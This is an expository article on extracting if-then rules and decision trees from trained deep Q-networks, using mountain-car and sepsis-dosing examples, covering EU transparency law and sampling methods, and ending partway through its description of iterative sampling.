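# Extracting if-then rules from trained deep Q-networks as a remedy for their opacity

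## How a deep Q-network chooses an action, and why the choice is hard to explain

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error which action to take in a given situation. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2013 to play Atari video games. The network outputs a score for each available action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. The choice is hard to explain because the scores come without reasons. Rule extraction is a proposed remedy. An algorithm collects the trained network's choices and fits if-then rules that imitate them, so that people can read what the system does and judge whether to rely on it.

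### States, actions and rewards

DQN is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step the controller receives a description of the current situation, the state s, and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward r. The controller is never told which action was right. Learning is also difficult because the consequences of an action may unfold over many later steps, and because the controller's own choices determine which data it learns from (Anzalone, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*).

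A policy is the mapping from states to actions that the controller follows. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the total reward over one run of the task. Most methods also discount rewards that lie further off, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the quantity to maximize is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

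### How the network learns its scores

The "Q" in the name stands for a function of a state and an action. Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Given correct Q-values, choosing is trivial, because the best policy simply takes the action with the largest one:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

In a very small problem, a table can hold a Q-value for every state-action pair. Screen images and continuous measurements produce far too many states for a table, so DQN instead uses a neural network, which applies the same adjustable numbers, called weights, to every state. The network takes a state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass computes the Q-values of all actions in that state.

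Training rests on a consistency requirement, the Bellman equation. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The training loss measures how far the network is from meeting that requirement:

(Q(s, a) − (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)))²

Suppose that early in training the network outputs −50 for an action, the action earns a reward of −1, and the best score in the next state is −52. With γ = 0.99, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−52) = −52.48, the gap is 2.48, and the loss is about 6.15. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to move the score toward −52.48. Because the target includes one of the network's own scores, the network learns partly from its own estimates, and the reward is the only outside feedback. Later versions make training more stable by computing the target with an older copy of the network.

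The examples for this training come from a replay memory, a store of past steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) kept the latest million frames of play and drew random batches from them, so each step could be used in many updates. Consecutive steps closely resemble each other, so drawing at random made the examples in a batch less alike. It also mixed data from many past versions of the policy, which damped feedback loops between what the controller did and what it learned. To keep the controller exploring, the algorithm chose some actions at random, and their share fell from 100 percent to 10 percent. The same network design, trained separately on seven games, outperformed earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

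DQN is no longer the default choice in reinforcement learning, but it remains a standard reference. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) uses it as the canonical value-based method, which learns scores and derives the policy from them. Its counterpart, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), the most widely used algorithms now combine both ideas, and PPO is a good starting point when in doubt. Seohong Park's 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* offers a reason for the shift. Errors in the training target accumulate over long tasks, and Park doubts that current Q-learning can handle problems with more than about a hundred meaningful decisions.

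Value-based methods still suit tasks in which the controller picks from a short list of options, such as the radio-network settings that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) surveys. Extensions of DQN have also kept improving. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six refinements to Rainbow, an earlier extension, and raised its score on 60 Atari games from 1.9 to 7.4, where 1 is human level. Training took less than 12 hours per game on a desktop PC.

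### The mountain car

A standard test problem illustrates how the scores are used. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, the flag stands at 0.5, and velocity runs from −0.07 to 0.07, with positive values meaning movement to the right. The controller can push left, do nothing, or push right. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car arrives, and a run lasts at most 200 steps.

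One push changes the velocity by 0.001, while gravity on the steepest stretch changes it by 0.0025. The car therefore cannot drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

In this example, the car is at position −0.5 with velocity 0.01, just right of the valley floor and rolling slowly to the right. If it pushed right continuously from here, it would stall near −0.2, well short of the flag. The velocities in the table follow from the task's equations of motion, but the Q-values are invented for illustration.

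| Action | Velocity after one step | Reward | Q-value (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.0088 | −1 | −64.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.0098 | −1 | −63.8 |
| Push right | 0.0108 | −1 | −63.4 |

The largest value is −63.4, so the controller pushes right. With γ = 0.99, the invented scores correspond to reaching the flag in 103, 101 and 100 steps. The two highest scores differ by less than one percent. Real Q-values also often differ by very small but important amounts, as Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) observe in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, where they trained readable controllers on DQNs for this and two other tasks.

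A user of such a system sees only the chosen action, "push right". An engineer with full access can also see all the weights, the activation of every unit (the number it passes on for this state), and the three scores. Yet if the user asks why the car pushed right, the engineer can say little more than "because −63.4 is larger than −63.8". That answer is correct, but the network always chooses the action with the highest score, so the same kind of answer would fit every decision it makes. A useful answer would mention the car and the hill, for example that the car is already rolling right and that pushing with the motion builds up the swing.

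### Where the opacity comes from

A deep Q-network's choices are hard to explain partly because of the network's size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Even a small mountain-car network with two hidden layers of 64 units fails this test, because it has more than 4,500 adjustable numbers. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) likewise considers it intractable to explain a network one parameter at a time. Lipton also points out that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network, so rules extracted from a Q-network may also be hard to follow if there are too many of them.

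A small network can still be hard to read, because the features it computes may not correspond to individual units. If one unit stood for "rolling right" and another for "near the valley floor", an engineer could read the activations as a description of the situation. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such units in DQNs that played blackjack and landed a simulated spacecraft. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they searched for the logical formula that best matched the states in which the unit was active. Some units were quite readable, such as one in the lander network that was active almost exactly when both legs touched the ground. Another matched its formula even more closely, but the formula combined high altitude, fast sideways motion and certain kinds of rotation in the air, a mixture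 with no everyday name. The networks had only three layers of 64 units. Jiang and colleagues chose that size because wider networks earned similar rewards but their individual units matched the formulas less well.

A common explanation for such mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features must share units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this hypothesis to robot controllers, where one quantity, such as the action of the gripper, is spread over several coordinates and each coordinate carries parts of many quantities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that units with several unrelated meanings do not by themselves prove superposition, since mixing also occurs in networks with enough units for every feature. The practical difficulty for the engineer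 is the same whether or not superposition causes the mixing.

The importance of examining units together seems to vary with the task. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) silenced groups of units in a controller that was not a DQN. When the task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart, the controller did best when single units correlated only weakly with the chosen action. On a simpler pendulum task, stronger correlations went with higher returns.

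The remaining source of opacity is specific to methods that learn by reward, and simplifying the network would not remove it. A Q-value sums up a long future in one number. In the mountain car, all three actions earn the same immediate reward, so their scores differ only because of what happens later, and the scores don't show what that is. The car can reach the flag by pushing right first, rolling back up the left slope and then making its final run. It can also turn back to the left at once and make the run from there. A score of −63.4 fits any route that takes about a hundred steps.

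In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use a small proof to argue that the future states behind a Q-value cannot in general be worked out after training, so an engineer who wants them has to record them while the network learns. In their example, a controller makes two decisions in a row. Whichever action it takes first, the better of its two second actions earns 2 and the worse earns 1. Both first actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, and nobody can tell from that value alone which path lies behind it. The proof depends on ties between equally good policies, and it concerns only what a person can infer from the Q-values. Someone with a simulator can run the policy forward and watch. Gozlan and Goldman (2026) do this in *SPOTting the Future* to build a tree of likely next steps. They argue that methods that highlight the influential inputs at a single moment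 miss long-term consequences.

Running the policy forward, however, shows what will happen, whereas the Q-value reflects the outcomes that training built into the estimate, and the two can differ. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past hands. It overestimated the chance of going bust and stopped drawing cards too early. A forward simulation would have shown the ordinary odds, which would not have explained why the player stopped early.

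### Kinds of explanation

Researchers divide the responses to this problem into two kinds. An inherently interpretable policy, such as a short list of rules, is readable in the form in which it runs and needs no separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that is not itself readable. Lipton notes that post-hoc explanations can be useful without showing how the model works, and that the reasons people give for their own decisions are of the same kind.

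Explanations also differ in scope. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) describe a local explanation as one that accounts for the network's output on a particular input, and a global explanation as one that tries to capture the whole mapping the network has learned. For the mountain car, "it pushed right just now because the car was rolling right" is a local explanation, while "it pushes in whatever direction the car is rolling" is a global one. The local explanation follows from the global one.

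Rule extraction normally aims at a global, post-hoc explanation. An algorithm presents the trained DQN, called the teacher, with many states, records its choices or its scores, and uses them to train a simpler model, called the surrogate, which is a decision tree or a set of rules. (Gevaert and colleagues call the surrogate a student, and some papers call the teacher an oracle.) If engineers run the rules in place of the network, the rules are themselves an inherently interpretable policy, and a reader can see exactly what determines each action. If the network stays in control, the rules only describe it, and their value as a description depends on fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the teacher.

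## The case for giving users rules

Papers that extract rules from a neural network usually justify the effort in a sentence or two of the introduction. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system suggests or takes actions that matter to people.
2. The people who use the system, or who live with its choices, cannot see why it makes them.
3. Without the reasons, they can neither contest a bad suggestion nor rely on a good one with justification.
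4. If-then rules are a form in which people already reason.
5. An algorithm can obtain rules from the trained network, and nobody has to give up the network to get them.

The conclusion is that developers should give users the rules.

Other papers make the case more briefly. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, in *ADESSE*, study programs that advise taxi drivers and the operators of firefighting aircraft. They note that people may ignore advice out of distrust or because the reason for it is unclear. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Adding Interpretability to Neural Knowledge DNA*, argue that opacity discourages the use of neural networks in healthcare, aviation and finance. They demonstrate their method on a maze of eight blocks, producing a tree that gives a direction based on the agent's current block. Such a gap between motive and experiment is not unusual, as the networks in the previous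 section drove a mountain car, played blackjack and landed a simulated spacecraft.

Most of the premises are empirical, and some are more secure than others. Whether a system's actions matter depends on where people use it. The premise that users cannot see the reasons for those actions holds for deep Q-networks in general. The premise about contesting and relying on advice is partly a matter of definition, because justified reliance requires some grounds. But those grounds need not be the system's own reasons, since a doctor may know the system's track record or the patient. Only experiments can settle whether people are worse at judging advice when it comes without an explanation.

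The case for giving users rules assumes that people reason in if-then form, a psychological claim that medical practice lends some support. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reports that international guidelines for septic shock recommend adding the drug vasopressin when a patient's need for other blood-pressure drugs rises, which is an if-then rule. This does not show that anyone can keep forty such rules in mind. The case also assumes that an algorithm can obtain the rules. Researchers have to check this technical premise for each network, because a rule set may not be both short and a close match to the network.

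The case also rests on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is a value judgment, that people should be able to question a system's advice even if this means giving something up. The other is that the rules contain the missing reasons. A rule set could predict every choice a network makes without describing what produced those choices.

### A network that advises on sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed formula for how much of each a patient needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a DQN on the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients to suggest doses. The state is 48 measurements for each four-hour window, including age, blood pressure and lactate, which is higher when tissues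 lack oxygen. Each treatment has five dose levels, from none to the top quarter of doses in the records, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 actions.

The network receives a reward of 15 if the patient survives and −15 if not, plus smaller amounts along the way. Each additional point on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, costs 0.125, and a rise in lactate costs up to 2. If a patient's SOFA score goes from 8 to 10 while lactate rises by one unit, the reward for that window is

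−0.125 × 2 − 2 × tanh(1) = −0.25 − 1.52 = −1.77

A one-unit rise in lactate therefore counts as much in the reward as about twelve SOFA points. A doctor might well want to question that choice by the designers, but rules extracted from the network would not reveal it, because they connect measurements to doses and leave out the reward.

The network learned only from records of past treatment. Raghu and colleagues compared its suggested doses with those doctors had given. Among patients with medium SOFA scores, mortality was lowest where the two agreed. This pattern did not hold for the sickest patients, those with scores above 15, probably because the records contained few such cases. Raghu and colleagues caution against relying on the network for these patients. The result for medium scores is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that factors outside the 48 measurements may have influenced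 it.

Suppose a doctor is treating a septic patient who also has heart failure, and the network suggests a high dose of fluid and no vasopressor. The doctor hesitates because heart failure can limit how much fluid a patient tolerates. She might ask the following questions.

| The doctor's question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which measurements led to this dose? | The conditions of a rule |
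| What change in the patient would change the advice? | The thresholds in the rules |
| How much better is this dose than the next best? | The network's Q-values |
| Did the network take the heart failure into account? | The list of inputs |
| Did the records contain enough patients like this one? | A count of similar cases |

An invented rule shows how the first two answers would help: "IF lactate is above 4 AND mean blood pressure is below 65 AND the SOFA score is below 10, THEN give a high dose of fluid and no vasopressor." The doctor can check the three conditions against the chart. She can also object that they don't distinguish a patient with heart failure from one with a healthy heart. The list of inputs confirms this, since it includes a summary score for chronic illness but no separate entry for heart failure. She then has a specific reason to override the advice, which the suggestion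 alone did not give her.

Other kinds of explanation address some of the questions that rules leave open. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive-care doctors made-up AI advice on sepsis in a simulated ward. The screen offered four explanations, none of them a rule: a description of the gap in Q-values, the predicted effect of a dose change on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases.

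Researchers continue to build such systems. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists several later Q-networks for sepsis and notes that one, which was projected to cut mortality by 8.2 percent, has limited interpretability. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a DQN trained on 34,186 surgeries to suggest fluids and vasopressors during operations. In January 2026, Kumar, Saran and colleagues were still proposing ways to make sepsis advice interpretable in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*. Festor and colleagues say these systems have been slow to reach the bedside because of concerns about patient safety and about whether clinicians trust them.

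Advice can be weak as well as opaque, and rules would make weak advice easier to read without improving it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a sepsis adviser on the records of 6,928 patients. The adviser used a model that compares each patient with similar past patients, rather than a DQN. Its advice scored better than the doctors' actual decisions overall, but the advantage disappeared in the complex cases where doctors most want support, such as patients with abnormal values in several organ systems.

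The same researchers also ran an experiment in which physicians saw a single recommended treatment for difficult cases. The physicians made optimal decisions 56.3 percent of the time, compared with the 31.8 percent they would have reached by always following the recommendation. They evidently used their own knowledge to correct much of the bad advice. The claim that users cannot contest a suggestion without being given reasons is therefore too strong, at least for experts. It is more plausible for users who know less about the task than the system's designers assumed, and for patients, who rarely have a specialist's grounds for disagreement.

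### Where the idea comes from

Rule extraction is a generation older than the deep Q-network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and dated the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks, held a workshop on the subject in 1996. Research then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and revived when deep learning made opacity a practical concern again.

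The field still uses the vocabulary of a 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle, which classified methods by the form of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, whether it needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation. Quality includes accuracy, which measures how often the rules give the right answer, and fidelity, which measures how often they give the same answer as the network. The two differ whenever the network is wrong, because a faithful rule set reproduces the network's mistakes. Quality also includes consistency, which means that separate training runs of the network lead to rules with the same predictions, and comprehensibility, which is usually measured by the number and length of the rules.

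Mark Craven gave the standard definition of the task in his 1996 doctoral thesis. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) quotes his definition, in which the method takes a trained network and its training data and should produce a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two goals conflict, since a longer rule list can follow the network more closely but is harder to read. The definition also requires only a match in behavior, so a description can fully meet it without resembling the calculations inside the network.

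Craven was writing about classifiers, which learn to sort examples into categories from a fixed training set. A DQN has no fixed training set. The states in its replay memory come largely from older versions of the policy, and the finished controller may encounter a different mix. Anyone applying Craven's definition to a DQN must therefore first decide which states the description should cover.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

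Andrews, Diederich and Tickle distinguished decompositional methods, which read the network's weights, from pedagogical methods, which query the network as a black box. Some methods combine the two.

A weight-reading method identifies the conditions under which each unit becomes active. For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs: low blood pressure, high lactate and low urine output. Each input has a weight of 2, and the unit switches on when the total exceeds 3. One "yes" gives 2 and two give 4, so the unit switches on when at least two of the three signs are present. This is called an M-of-N rule. The method repeats this analysis for every unit, then combines the results into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs.

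Combining rules across layers can make their number grow rapidly. Suppose a rule about one layer has three conditions, and four different rules about the layer below can make each condition true. Substituting them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer down multiplies the number again. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) found only two earlier weight-reading methods that could handle deep networks of any design, and the running time of both grows exponentially. Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids this growth by treating a rule's whole condition as one yes-or-no question and learning to predict the answer directly from the network's inputs. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the data.

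A querying method uses only the network's outputs, not its weights. The best-known early example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which grows a decision tree with M-of-N tests at its branches. When too few of the original examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates new ones and uses the network to label them. Hailesilassie recommended querying for deep networks because the number of hidden layers makes no difference to it.

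Researchers who extract rules from DQNs mostly query the network, and its design gives them further reasons to do so. The older methods, which read the weights, rely on units settling into a few distinct values, so that each output is either on or off. The sepsis network outputs 25 real numbers, and the largest determines the action. A rule describing when a single output is high would be of little use, because all 25 can be high when the patient is close to recovery. Querying avoids this problem by recording only the winning action. It also takes little compute, since one pass through the network labels a state, and the same program works for a plain DQN and its many extensions. ECLAIRE also needs only the winning action and access to the hidden layers, so researchers could apply it to a DQN. They now probably prefer querying more because it is convenient than because it is necessary.

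Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that querying makes no use of the intermediate features that the network has learned. Querying also provides no information about states that nobody presents to the network. A simulator can supply as many mountain car states as needed, but for sepsis there are only hospital records, and an arbitrary combination of 48 measurements may describe a patient who could not exist.

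One practical advantage of rules is that users can in principle extract them without access to a model's weights. In *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, Dao and Lee (2020) sort explanation methods by the access they require, and note that customers who can only send inputs to a model and receive outputs must approximate it from outside. A hospital could, for example, extract rules this way from a dosing system whose manufacturer keeps the weights secret.

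### What the rules should make possible

Advocates of rule extraction claim five main benefits: explanation, trust, debugging, verification and new knowledge. The case for explanation is the most direct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stress that one rule set can explain both a single decision and the network as a whole, whereas most rival methods in their basic form explain only one of these. Trust is a less certain benefit, because an explanation that makes people accept more advice helps only if the advice is good. The evidence on this comes later.

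Rules can help with debugging by exposing a model's faults. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that critics found early sepsis models recommended nonsensical actions and systematically undertreated the more severe cases. A rule such as "IF the SOFA score is above 15, THEN give no vasopressor" would make that kind of fault hard to miss. But rules are not the only way to find it. Raghu and colleagues discovered their network's weakness among the sickest patients by plotting its doses against the doctors' doses for each level of severity.

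Verification is more ambitious because it requires showing that a system never does certain things. Hailesilassie lists it among the uses of extracted rules, along with hazard mitigation and traceability. However, a proof about the rules applies to the network only to the extent that the two agree.

Rules might give experts new knowledge if a network has found something in the data that they have missed. A recent case shows both the appeal and the danger. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning on the records of 14,453 patients to determine when doctors should start vasopressin. According to Lesnick's summary on the site JournalFeed, the model recommended the drug for 87 percent of patients, while doctors had given it to 31 percent, and it recommended starting earlier. Patients whose treatment agreed with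 the model died less often. Any doctor can understand the lesson, which was to start vasopressin earlier and in more patients.

In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported on a randomized trial in which starting vasopressin earlier reduced neither mortality nor other harms. The trial does not refute the model outright, because it compared earlier with later treatment rather than testing the model's advice for each patient. It does show that making a rule readable does little to make it true, though readability lets people state the rule, doubt it and test it.

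### What EU law requires

Some papers add a legal argument. Dao and Lee write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, included "a right of interpretability" in its clauses on automated decisions. The regulation contains no right under that name, and it does not specify what type of model developers must use.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in recital 71. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding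 by itself.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice clarified what the right to information requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might suffice, and the thresholds in an if-then rule can convey this. But rules that merely imitate a network may not meet the "actually applied" requirement, since the network produced the decision.

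A sepsis adviser usually falls outside Article 22, because a doctor makes the decision. This could change if doctors routinely approved its suggestions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the claim. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits and disregard its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, but only for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Dosing software would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is a listed use, so Article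 86 would not cover it. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to a sepsis adviser. Under the Act as adopted, they start in August 2027 for such devices, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone that date.

Both laws require information that certain people can understand and use, but neither requires an interpretable model. A developer may supply that information with rules, with another kind of explanation, or with a model that needs no explanation. The legal argument therefore supports giving users reasons, without favoring rules over the alternatives.

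### Explaining the network or replacing it

The argument for rules depends on whether they explain the network or replace it. The screen could show a rule next to the dose that the sepsis network suggests, or the dose could come from the rules themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues allow for both uses by reporting their rule sets' fidelity to the network and, in case someone wants to use the rules alone, their accuracy on the task.

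Suppose that a rule set gives the same dose as the sepsis network in 95 of 100 patient states. If the rules are used to explain the network's doses, the doctor will notice the contradiction in the other five states. In the 95 where the doses agree, she cannot tell whether the network's dose depended on different factors from those in the rule. If the rules replace the network, neither problem arises, because the rule she reads determines the dose. The five differences then matter only if the rules' doses are worse than the network's, and some may be better, since the network is not always right.

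When extracted rules replace the network, they should be judged by how well they perform, and their fidelity to the network matters only insofar as it helps them perform well. Verification is also easier, because whatever engineers prove about the rules holds for the controller in use.

Users can keep the network only if the rules are used to explain it rather than replace it. They then get the network's full performance and reasons as well, but the reasons may be wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this arrangement for high-stakes decisions and recommends models that are interpretable from the start. Replacing the network with rules meets part of her objection, but the hospital then loses any performance that the rules fail to reproduce.

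## Learning a decision tree from the network's recorded choices

Engineers usually extract rules from a deep Q-network by fitting a decision tree to examples of the network's choices, whether the rules are meant to explain the network or replace it. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the state. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. Fitting the tree takes seconds on small tasks. Choosing the examples is harder, because a tree can copy the network almost perfectly on one set of states and still fail at the task.

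### Run, record, fit

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic method in three steps:

1. Train the teacher on the task.
2. Let the teacher perform the task many times, and record the state and the chosen action at every step.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.

Researchers then run the tree on the task and compare its return with the network's. The method uses neither the network's weights nor its Q-values, so it works for any controller, including one written by hand.

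The DQN trained for the mountain car had an average return of −101, so the car took about 101 steps to reach the flag. A tree with three levels of questions had a similar return. Each path from the top question, the root, down to a leaf gives one rule, and the answers along the path are its conditions. The tree has six leaves, so it gives six rules. In the table, x is the position, v is the velocity, and the thresholds are rounded.

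| Conditions | Action |
|---|---|
| v ≤ −0.0136 and x ≤ −0.849 | Push left |
| −0.0136 < v ≤ −0.00002 and x ≤ −0.849 | Do nothing |
| v ≤ −0.00002 and x > −0.849 | Push left |
| −0.00002 < v ≤ 0.0132 and x ≤ −0.415 | Push right |
| −0.00002 < v ≤ 0.0132 and x > −0.415 | Push left |
| v > 0.0132 | Push right |

The car from the earlier example, at position −0.5 with velocity 0.01, meets the conditions of the fourth row, so the tree selects a push to the right. Most of the rules call for pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. The main exception is the fifth row, which covers a car that has started up the right-hand slope too slowly to get far. Pushing left sends it back sooner to gather speed on the other side.

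By reading the rules, Engelhardt and colleagues also found one that hardly mattered. When they replaced "do nothing" with "push left", the return stayed at about −105, and the left half of the tree shrank to "if the car is rolling left, push left". The result closely resembled a rule they had written by hand before the experiment, which had a return of −106.

### How the algorithm picks a question

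Most of these trees come from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from 1984. It picks one question at a time. For every variable, it tries every threshold that separates two recorded values, and it measures how well each question sorts the actions into separate groups. A common measure is the Gini impurity of a group,

1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of action k in the group. The impurity is 0 if all states in the group have the same action, and 0.5 if two actions are equally common.

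In an invented record of ten mountain car states, the network pushed left five times and right five times. The impurity is 0.5 before any question splits the record. For each possible question, CART averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size, and then compares these averages.

| Question | States with "yes" | States with "no" | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is v ≤ 0? | 4 left, 0 right | 1 left, 5 right | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167 |
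| Is x ≤ −0.5? | 3 left, 2 right | 2 left, 3 right | 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48 |

Velocity separates the actions far better, so CART splits on velocity first. It then repeats the search within each group until each group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. It labels each leaf with the most common action among its states.

CART never revises an earlier question, which causes trouble when two variables matter only in combination. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task in which the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition is informative alone, so CART has no good first question. Its trees scored 0.34 at a depth of three levels, where 0 is the score for random choices and 1 is the score for the best policy. Vos and Verwer found a tree of the same depth with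 a perfect score by optimizing all of its questions together instead of one at a time.

CART also tends to grow large trees, because it keeps adding questions as long as they separate the recorded choices better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted a tree to a mountain car DQN. Its return was almost the same as the network's (−102 against −101), but it grew to about 340 leaves, whereas six had been enough for Engelhardt and colleagues. The problem gets worse with more inputs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees fitted to 100,000 recorded choices with 50 inputs had about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15. Engineers therefore limit the depth in advance or prune the tree afterwards.

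### Questions about a weighted sum

Each CART question concerns a single variable. If the border between "push left" and "push right" runs diagonally through position and velocity, CART has to approximate it with a staircase of many small steps. An oblique tree can draw the diagonal with a single question, because it compares a weighted sum of the measurements o₁ to oₙ with a threshold τ:

w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₙoₙ ≤ τ

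*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that a test on a single variable is a special case of a test on a weighted sum of variables, with all weights but one set to zero.

Good weights are harder to find than a good threshold because no program can try every combination. *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees* (2020) offers two methods. One uses a support vector machine, a standard technique for finding a line that divides two groups. The other uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, much as neural network training does. Oblique trees need fewer questions, but each question is harder to read. A sum of position and velocity has no everyday meaning, and with eight inputs each question contains eight weights.

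### Why a good teacher leaves a misleading record

The basic method failed on a task where the controller must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. A follow-up paper, *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023), traced such failures to the recorded states.

A good teacher network swings the pendulum up quickly and then holds it still for the rest of the run, so the pendulum is upright in nearly all recorded states. If the swing-up takes 20 of 200 steps, a tree that balances perfectly but gets every swing-up choice wrong would match 90 percent of the recorded choices and still never raise the pendulum.

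The record also omits states that a good teacher has learned to avoid. The tree is an imperfect copy, so it eventually makes a mistake that leads into one of those states. It has no training examples there, so it may choose the wrong action again. Unlike a mistake in ordinary classification, a mistake in a control task changes all the states that follow. Even a tree that errs on 1 percent of steps has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, if the mistakes are independent.

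### Three ways to choose the states

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three sampling methods, giving each a total of 30,000 states. The basic method, episode sampling (EPS), records only the teacher's own runs.

Bounding-box sampling (BB) also starts from those runs, but uses them only to find each variable's range. It widens that range at each end by 1.5 times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the recorded values. If a pole's angle ran from −0.2 to 0.2 and the middle half spanned 0.1, the range would become −0.35 to 0.35. The algorithm then draws states at random from the widened ranges and queries the teacher about each one. This removes the oversampling, but some of the states may be physically impossible. The pendulum task, for example, describes the angle by its sine and cosine, and two numbers drawn independently would rarely be the sine and cosine of the same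 angle, so Engelhardt and colleagues had to draw the angle first and calculate both values from it.

A state can also be possible but irrelevant. The mountain car DQN chose "push right" in an odd patch of states that its runs never entered. Bounding-box sampling collected examples from this patch, so some of the questions in the trees served to reproduce those choices.

Iterative sampling (ITER) lets the trees themselves determine where more examples are necessary:

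1. Record 20,000 states and actions from the teacher's runs.
2. Fit ten trees, let each perform the task, and pick the tree with the highest return so far.
3. Draw 1,000 of the states that this tree visited, query the teacher about the right action in each, and add the answers to the record.
4. Repeat the fitting and sampling for ten rounds, and keep the best tree overall.

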